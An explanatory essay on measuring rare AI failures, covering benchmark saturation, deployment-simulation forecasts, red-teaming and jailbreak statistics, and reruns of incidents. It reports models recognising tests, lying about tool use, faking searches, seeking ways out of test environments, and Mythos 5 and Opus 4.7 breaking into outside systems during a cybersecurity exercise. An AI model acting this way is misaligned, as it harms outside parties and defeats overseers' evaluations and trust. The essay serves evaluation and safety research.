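Anthropic has built at least one replacement that is not yet saturated. In its CoBench test, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages from when a real technical problem arose, and has to find the cause that engineers eventually found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and takes the results as evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, possibly because it carried out shorter investigations in the test, even though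 staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. METR, an outside evaluator, also found Mythos 5.1 below expert level on the tasks that required the most judgement, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on Anthropic's own staff.

### What harder questions, repeats and rewordings restore

The obvious remedy for saturation is to write harder questions. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the best of three well-known models scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025. That low score reflects this filtering as well as the models' ability.

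A test can be hard for models without being hard for people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models solved only 65.6% of them, even with three tries at each question.

Anthropic made its election test harder by replacing single requests with longer conversations, in which a user keeps trying after the model declines. Recent Claude models responded appropriately in 88% to 93% of these conversations, and the failures showed specific weaknesses. For example, when a user repeatedly asked for a list of invented political supporters, Mythos 5.1 kept declining but explained in its refusals how someone could construct one. The harder test produced enough failures to learn from but was still too small to rank the models, because the margins of error were 4 to 6 percentage points, about as large as the differences between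 the models.

Developers can also get more information from easy questions by asking them repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find simple, in 136 families of four closely related questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, the average fell to 85.8%.

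The stricter rule, which required a model to be right every time, also separated the models much better. Under it, 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored from 18.6% to 92.4%. When one right answer in four tries was enough, the same 12 all scored between 98.5% and 100%.

The best models' errors were concentrated in certain families of questions. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The best models did this much more often. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

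These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that had produced a failure from at least one of five models in four tries. They also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

Rewording a question tests whether success depends on how the question is phrased. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model solved 93.8% of the original problems. Under at least one rewording, 18% of its successes became failures and 64% of its failures became successes. A developer who investigated a single failure could easily mistake an effect of the phrasing for a missing ability. The figures depend partly on how many rewordings the researchers tried, since each one is another chance for the answer to change.

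Harder questions produce failures again, and repeating or rewording questions shows how reliably a model succeeds. But a model that recognises a test will probably recognise it again when it is repeated, and none of these changes shows how often the model will fail in real use.

### How easily models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first had GPT-5.2 perform tasks from traditional evaluations, then gave the complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions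 or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested during the original run. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the written reasoning from those runs for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as deception or cheating. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Their third, broader measure counted any reasoning about how someone might oversee or score the model, which they call metagaming. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

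It is hard to tell from these figures how large the problem is. Asking a model to spot tests may overstate it, while searching the model's reasoning misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. The detector also labels nearly every traditional test as a test, so a developer can't use it to tell which of them is the most realistic.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but in the alignment tests the model's reasoning about being tested seemed to affect some of its decisions. Building the test from real conversations is a more direct approach than removing the obvious clues one by one.

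### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its version of this approach deployment simulation. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
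4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts, and the developer no longer changes them.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

For example, if the medicine assistant's next version gave 20 wrong doses in 200,000 regenerated replies, the developer would forecast 10 wrong doses per 100,000 replies in actual use. A score on difficult questions doesn't estimate that rate. The developer can also compare the forecast with the actual rate to learn how far to trust the next forecast.

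Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and left out business customers, users who had not agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited content and false claims to have finished a task.

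The replayed conversations looked real to the models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. The other two measures of evaluation awareness were also much closer to their levels in real use than to their levels in traditional alignment tests.

Tasks for agents are harder to replay, because the new model may try to open a file, run a program or change a website. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the response to each action. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and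 simulated runs and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had all of it. Runs that look real don't necessarily produce realistic failure rates, but when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the original runs.

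### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the replayed conversations predicted whether prohibited content would become more or less common with each new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts seven times (54%).

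The difference comes from five cases, three of which illustrate saturation. On the difficult prompts about extremism, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The replayed conversations gave the right direction for all three changes, although the forecast for GPT-5.4 was only 1.3. Thirteen cases are too few to put much weight on the exact percentages, but the difficult prompts clearly failed to detect an 18-fold rise in real use.

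It was much harder to improve on a forecast that nothing would change. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replaying conversations estimated GPT-5.4's rate better than the previous model's rate did, but it was no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the replay did better for eight of these. It did better for only three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

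The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The rate at which the model lied about its use of tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 207 in GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The replay predicted that this rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

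To find out why the largest errors occurred, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates of misbehaviour should have matched those in real use, but for some kinds they were far off. The largest errors therefore came mostly from how the replay ran the model, not from changes in what people were asking. If the replay had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since fixed. OpenAI puts the median error across all forecasts at a factor of 1.5, which would be good enough for many decisions if developers could rule out occasional errors by a factor of 20.

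The forecasts were also less of a blind test than the procedure suggests. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they improved the replay and revised the predictions. The original predictions were not significantly better than those based on the difficult prompts or on the assumption of no change. The revised ones did beat those based on the difficult prompts, but the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a calculation error in the comparison.

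The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested even less. When the researchers applied it to replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced. But they already knew about the problem, and it was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

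### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations from 2023 and 2024 with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

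In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the old conversations even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to real use. The users could not have been trying to provoke it, because models at the time did not have the problem. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

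Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents. The WildChat conversations in the sample have little in common with a day of programming work. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

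This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave in much more serious situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, less encouragingly, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common failings, such as inventing facts or agreeing to things the model should refuse. If so, both methods rank models by how often they fail in ordinary ways, and a model could come top of both rankings while having a rare and dangerous flaw. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

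### Failures that replayed conversations miss

A replay of one million conversations would probably include no case of the swapped doses, which occur once in ten million. For a 95% chance of including one, the developer would have to replay 30 million, and would still have to find a single bad reply among them. If recognising a new kind of failure took ten cases, the developer would have to replay about 100 million conversations on average. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming and other targeted tests are still needed for rarer failures.

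Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare failures in situations that the records already contain, but not in situations that nobody has been in yet. People seldom ask a model to do something they know it can't do, so conversations with an older model contain few of the requests that a more capable one will get. For example, a company that has only asked an agent to fix individual bugs in its software has no record of asking one to rebuild the whole system.

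The method also replays only one reply per conversation. The researchers found no meaningful benefit from simulating more, but they were forecasting fairly common misbehaviour in a chat assistant. The method would more easily miss a failure that builds up over hundreds of steps or one that involves several agents, such as when copies of Mythos 5 shut down one another's processes.

Developers can invent situations that have not yet occurred, and Anthropic's automated audit does this with about 2,100 scenarios. But Anthropic lists several weaknesses that the audit shares with replayed conversations, including limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together. The audit also includes too few impossible tasks, even though such tasks have led models to look for ways out of their test environments. Most of its scenarios are in English, so it would be unlikely to catch an assistant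 that swaps two children's doses only when their parent switches to Spanish.

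## What red-teaming shows when it finds only unusual flaws

Red-teamers can test what happens when a parent switches to Spanish, or any other odd combination they think of, without waiting for it to occur. This means they can find failures too rare to turn up in a million replayed conversations.

Suppose red-teamers make 10,000 attempts to get a dangerous dose out of the medicine assistant, and one succeeds. This proves that the assistant can fail in this way, but not that it fails once in 10,000 conversations, because the red-teamers weren't typing what parents type. Perhaps no parent will ever send the message that worked, or a simpler message that nobody tried causes the same failure every day. Estimating how often the failure happens in real use requires correcting for how the testers provoked it, as in importance sampling.

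An unsuccessful search is just as easy to misread. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03% on the success rate of similar attempts by the same people. That limit doesn't apply to other people using other methods.

### Three explanations for a list of exotic flaws

If red-teamers report only strange flaws, the assistant may be robust, with only strange flaws left to find. The developer may instead have patched the easily found flaws that earlier testers reported without fixing closely related ones. The red-teamers may also share a blind spot. For example, ten programmers who speak only English could all miss a mistake that a bilingual parent would run into within a week.

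The list of flaws would look the same in each case, so the developer needs other evidence.

| Explanation | Variations on flaws already fixed | A new team with different skills | Easy flaws planted in a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is robust | Rarely work | Finds little | The first team finds them |
| The developer patched only the known flaws | Often work | Finds relatives of the old flaws | The first team finds them |
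| The searchers share a blind spot | May or may not work | Finds easy flaws | The first team misses some kinds |

Someone outside the first team has to choose the planted flaws, because the team can't plant a kind of flaw it hasn't thought of.

Comparing two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are. If one team finds 12 and another, working independently, finds 10, with eight flaws in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 120. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same blind spot, because they will then find mostly the same flaws.

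Anthropic seems to have encountered a blind spot when it tested Claude models for prompt injection in coding tasks. Shade, an automated attacker made by the AI security company Gray Swan, could not find a successful attack on the latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. Without extra safeguards, the new version hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts. When given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 57.5% of the scenarios.

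Those successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If each attempt had had a 7% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have produced at least one success in each of the 40.

The retrained attacker never succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview when the model could reason before acting. This is better evidence of robustness than the original tool's failure, because the retrained attacker had broken similar models. But the result may not apply to other kinds of work. When Mythos Preview operated a computer through its screen, an attacker succeeded against it in three of 14 scenarios.

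### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

Red-teamers can estimate how much their own search has left undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of flaw that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of attempts

Suppose the 12 flaws are all of different kinds, and nine of them appeared only once in the 10,000 attempts. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of flaw is about 9/10,000, or 0.09%, so the team can expect to find another after about 1,100 more attempts. Because nine is a small number, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.17%.

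If a kind of flaw appears with probability r per attempt, the chance that the first n attempts miss it and the next one finds it is r(1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n attempts is nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first chance when r is small. Adding these chances over all kinds of flaw gives the estimate.

The sum is also the residual failure rate from the survival formula, so a tester can estimate that rate without knowing how many failure modes exist or how rare each one is. In the earlier example with 101,010 failure modes, a tester who recorded every failure in ten million uses would see about 990 modes exactly once. Dividing 990 by ten million gives 0.0099%, the residual rate in the table.

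Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to make it fail. In *STADS* (2018), each new path an input takes through the software counts as a new species. The chance of discovering a new path is an upper bound on the chance of discovering a new vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The bound is useful when the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, because it will still have found plenty of paths.

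According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers only an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a better tool may find in an hour a flaw that the tester's tool would take years to find.

It also assumes that every attempt is a random draw from the same set of possibilities, but when human red-teamers find something that works, they try variations of it. If the team spent its next 20 attempts on one of the nine one-off flaws and several worked, that flaw would no longer count as seen once. The estimate would fall to about 0.08%, although the team had learned nothing about the flaws it hadn't found. If the team did the same with all nine, the estimate would fall to zero.

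A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, can distort the estimate in the other direction. If it pays only for the first report of each flaw, nobody has a reason to report repeats, so even a common flaw appears only once. A developer who wants a meaningful estimate could run a fixed, automated search alongside the human one and count only the automated results.

Even where the assumptions hold, finding more flaws soon takes far more resources. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk reported tests on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, the same fuzzer finds all the known bugs in half the time. But each new bug found in the same 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about 1,000 times as many machines.

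### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

Since the number of flaws found depends heavily on the search, some testers record how much effort a successful attack took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Testers got the first to help with biological misuse in ten minutes using a publicly known flaw, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second.

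That is about a 40-fold increase, but it comes from comparing only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Jailbreaking was often much easier for other systems and other kinds of misuse, and some harmful requests worked without any jailbreak. More capable models were not clearly harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment. The seven-hour figure is therefore evidence of how well one developer defended one area, but a poor guide to the rest of its system.

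Bug bounties can bring in far more hours of testing. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then changed the classifiers, partly because they blocked too many harmless requests, and opened a new version to the public for a week. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

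The results don't establish that the second version was weaker. If such a crowd finds one universal jailbreak in every 4,000 hours on average, the first result would occur almost half the time.

By July 2026, the estimated cost of getting a leading model to reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks differed more than 100-fold between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these estimates, which FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, made for four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter someone who was merely curious, but not a well-funded group.

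In testing for prompt injection, the problem has been keeping the attacks difficult enough. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that expert red-teamers developed against earlier models, chosen because they worked on several of those models. After 100 attempts, the chance of a successful attack was 9.6% for Opus 4.8, 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic considers the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that too few attacks succeed for precise measurement.

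Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bounty in which experts attacked the models directly, without knowing which model was which. There were 12 scenarios, four each for coding, browsing and other tool use. Opus 4.8 came between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. The old attacks had put the three Claude models in the same order, so they were still useful for ranking the models, though they were a poor guide to how easily a new attack would succeed.

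Opus 4.8 had almost completely resisted Anthropic's previous automated attacks on web-browsing models. Professional red-teamers then developed new attacks in more complicated settings. Without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the 129 settings. With safeguards, these figures fell to 0.5% and 3.9%.

Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.8 in this test but better in the bounty. It may have done worse here because the professionals had developed their attacks against it. They might have found different weaknesses if they had practised on Opus 4.8.

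Because the bounty let each person submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, its success rates also reflected how many failed attempts people made before they succeeded or gave up.

### Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

If a system had a fixed number of flaws and developers fixed each one for good, a long search would eventually find them all. Researchers have argued for two decades over whether this happens with ordinary software. In 2005, Eric Rescorla examined public vulnerability records and found no clear evidence that years of searching had depleted the supply of flaws. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more hopeful evidence in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent over seven and a half years.

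A falling number of reports can mean fewer flaws remain, or that people have run out of ways to find them. The year 2026 provided a rough test, because people suddenly got better at finding flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them using AI.

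Forecasters had expected far fewer. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs for 2026, a figure that had already been raised mid-year.

Part of the growth has other causes. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so they record more flaws, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. But that can't easily explain the increase at individual companies whose products people had already searched for flaws for decades. According to The Next Web, Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft fixed 206 in June and a record 622 in July. Some of those flaws were probably in new code, but new code is unlikely to explain a threefold increase in one month.

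These figures are consistent with Böhme and Falk, who studied what happens when people run more copies of the same fuzzer. A better tool changes the chance of finding each flaw. A flaw that one tool finds once in a billion attempts might take another tool only a thousand. Once the new tools have found what they can, discoveries may slow again, and the software may look almost free of flaws until someone builds a better tool. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computing to argue that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited.

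Most of the newly found flaws have not yet done any harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for the year, about 1.4% of the total. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%. On this evidence, the flaws found with AI are about as dangerous as the rest.

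The share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 and has been steady only within 2026. It also compares the flaws newly listed as exploited with the flaws published in the same period, and the two groups need not overlap. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so it is too early to know how many of the newly published flaws they will use.

When a red team seems to have found all of an AI system's flaws, it may only have run out of ideas for finding more. Developers can check this by keeping old models and attacking them again whenever a better attacker becomes available. If the new attacker finds many easy flaws in a model that an earlier team had declared nearly clean, the earlier result mostly reflected the limits of that team.

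### Whether rare flaws should come first

A developer with limited staff might have to choose whether to fix an unusual flaw or a common, milder one first. For accidents, the formula for expected harm gives a reasonable answer. Suppose the medicine assistant leaves out a warning about drowsiness in one conversation in 1,000, at an average cost of $5, and makes a mistake that costs $20,000 in one conversation in ten million. At ten million conversations a day, the missing warnings cost $50,000 a day and the rare mistake costs $20,000, so the developer should fix the warnings first.

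The calculation doesn't work when people can cause the failure on purpose. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take someone else a few seconds to copy, so its past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes an AI agent that found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within seven days, five more.

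That is a reason to fix severe flaws that are easy to reuse, but not to put every rare flaw first. Security teams already make this distinction. Cornelißen describes how CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets deadlines for government departments based on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, departments have three days to fix the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now handle minor flaws in public and keep private reporting for serious ones. More than 90% of the reports they received in recent years were below that level.

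AI developers could use similar criteria, but for the most severe misuse they can't wait until someone exploits a flaw. A single biological weapon could do more harm than years of bad advice about drowsiness. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate defences on biological misuse, as some already do, even if almost nobody attempts it.

That choice hurts people who encounter the common failures. Fixes for common failures are also easier to confirm. After patching a jailbreak, the medicine assistant's developer could check that the known attack no longer worked, but would need another search, preferably by different people, to learn how hard it was to find a new attack.

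## What can be learned from a single incident

A developer who struggles to find new failures can study the known ones more closely. A single incident reveals little about how often a system fails, but it may show how the failure works. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, gives the example of taking apart a mechanical clock. Someone who has studied one clock this way can more quickly diagnose a broken clock from another maker.

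In research on organisations, *Experiencing the Improbable* similarly distinguishes between seeing a rare event as a probability to estimate and seeing it as an opportunity to make sense of one unusual case.

### How organisations enlarge a small sample

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations with few past events to learn from can still learn by examining one event in more detail, interpreting it in several ways, and imagining events that nearly happened.

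The developer of the medicine assistant could do all of this with a single case of swapped doses. Reading the forty messages closely and talking to the parent and the pharmacist would yield dozens of observations from one bad outcome. One engineer might see a language problem, another might see a memory problem, and a third might think it was a mistake to let one conversation cover two patients. The team could also ask what would have happened if the younger child had been a baby, or if no pharmacist had seen the answer.

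March and colleagues judge such learning by its reliability and its validity. It is reliable if people in the organisation come to share a stable interpretation, and valid if that interpretation is correct. The two can conflict. A team that quickly agrees on the language explanation can start work on a fix but may stop looking for the real cause, while one that keeps every explanation open may never fix anything. March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge.

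*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* describes effective learning from rare events as uncommon, partly because people under uncertainty fall back on wishful thinking and prior beliefs. People are also unlikely to learn from an event if they think they have nothing to learn.

### Running an incident again

An AI developer can often find out how an incident might have gone differently by running it again, while most organisations can only imagine the alternatives. Rerunning the incident concentrates all the effort on one conversation that is known to have gone wrong, unlike regenerating replies across ordinary traffic.

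The developer first restores everything that was in place before the bad reply, including the model version, standing instructions, settings and earlier messages. The assistant then writes the next reply 2,000 times. It might swap the doses in 60 of them, or 3%. If the rate were much lower, the developer would need importance sampling.

Next, the developer changes one feature of the conversation at a time and runs each version 2,000 times.

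| Version of the conversation | Swapped doses in 2,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| Full names instead of nicknames | 55 |
| Unrelated messages removed | 63 |
| English throughout | 4 |
| Spanish throughout | 6 |

The first three counts differ by no more than chance would explain, so the nicknames and the length of the conversation probably don't matter much. The switch between languages does matter, and Spanish alone does not cause the problem. Each edit has to leave the other features intact. Keeping only the last ten messages, for example, would have been a poor test of length, because it would also have removed the switch and perhaps the children's weights.

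Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause if another feature is enough to produce the same failure. If nicknames and similar drug names were each enough to cause the swap, it would still happen after either one was removed, and both would look harmless. Testing many features also makes it more likely that an irrelevant one will look like a cause. With a 5% false positive rate, a developer who tests 20 irrelevant features should expect one false positive on average.

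The 3% rate also helps explain why the failure is so rare in public use. If the assistant swaps doses in one conversation in ten million, and does so 3% of the time in conversations like this one, then about one conversation in 300,000 is of this kind. Such conversations are probably more common than that. The developer is studying this one because it failed, so its failure rate is likely to be above average for its kind.

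Finally, the developer tests possible fixes. Someone who hasn't seen the fixes writes 50 altered conversations, such as one about three children whose parent switches to Portuguese, and the assistant answers each one 100 times.

| Version of the assistant | Swaps in 2,000 reruns of the original | Swaps in 5,000 replies to altered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 60 | 110 |
| Trained on a corrected copy of the conversation | 0 | 95 |
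| Trained to keep bank customers' accounts apart across languages | 5 | 9 |

A developer who reran only the original conversation would choose the corrected copy, even though it has hardly any effect elsewhere. The training on bank accounts is much better, although it doesn't completely fix the original conversation. This test is limited because the 5,000 replies come from only 50 conversations, all modelled on one incident.

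### What Anthropic learned by rerunning its cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic used these methods to investigate the 2026 incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises built by another company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed, then got into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company later decided that the models' writing alone did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs.

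To test the explanation, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at important moments, edited the evidence the model could see, and let the model continue. When a rerun covered several steps, another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems. An AI grader then judged whether the model being tested had taken the harmful action.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it had explained away. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions.

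The reruns suggested that a mistaken belief did not fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. At the point where it had committed to its plan, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time, and this rose to 88% when it was given stronger evidence that the target was real. But it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the extra evidence. If it had acted only because it overlooked the evidence, more obvious evidence should have stopped it more often.

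The model did behave differently when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet. It never published the software by its original route in those reruns, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. It may have cared about real harm but needed near-certainty before it would stop. The 88% includes remarks that only allowed for the possibility, so the model may still have thought a simulation more likely.

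The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step, it stopped 40% of the time. A developer who tested the reminder only just before the next step would greatly overestimate how well it worked.

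### When the recorded outcome was lucky

In another incident, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. This transcript alone can't show whether the model reliably stops once it recognises a real victim, though a reader might conclude that it does.

When Anthropic reran that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. The real name therefore seems to have mattered, but even with it, the model was unlikely to stop at that moment.

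The model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The reruns also revealed differences between incidents that looked alike. Unlike Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic tested this explanation by adding different information to the transcript.

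| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading pages or data. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised that it was. Training models to recognise real systems would therefore do little to prevent this incident, even though both models had broken into someone else's computers.

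Anthropic also replayed the incidents with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time when it started from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always continued when it started from the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours. Either test alone would have been badly misleading about Opus 5.

### What the reruns left uncertain

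The investigation didn't settle whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions could cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when it was told that nobody monitoring the run would read the reply. The model may have been hiding doubts, or the wording may have changed its answer.

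Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the resulting description included signs that the environment was real. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as only weak evidence.

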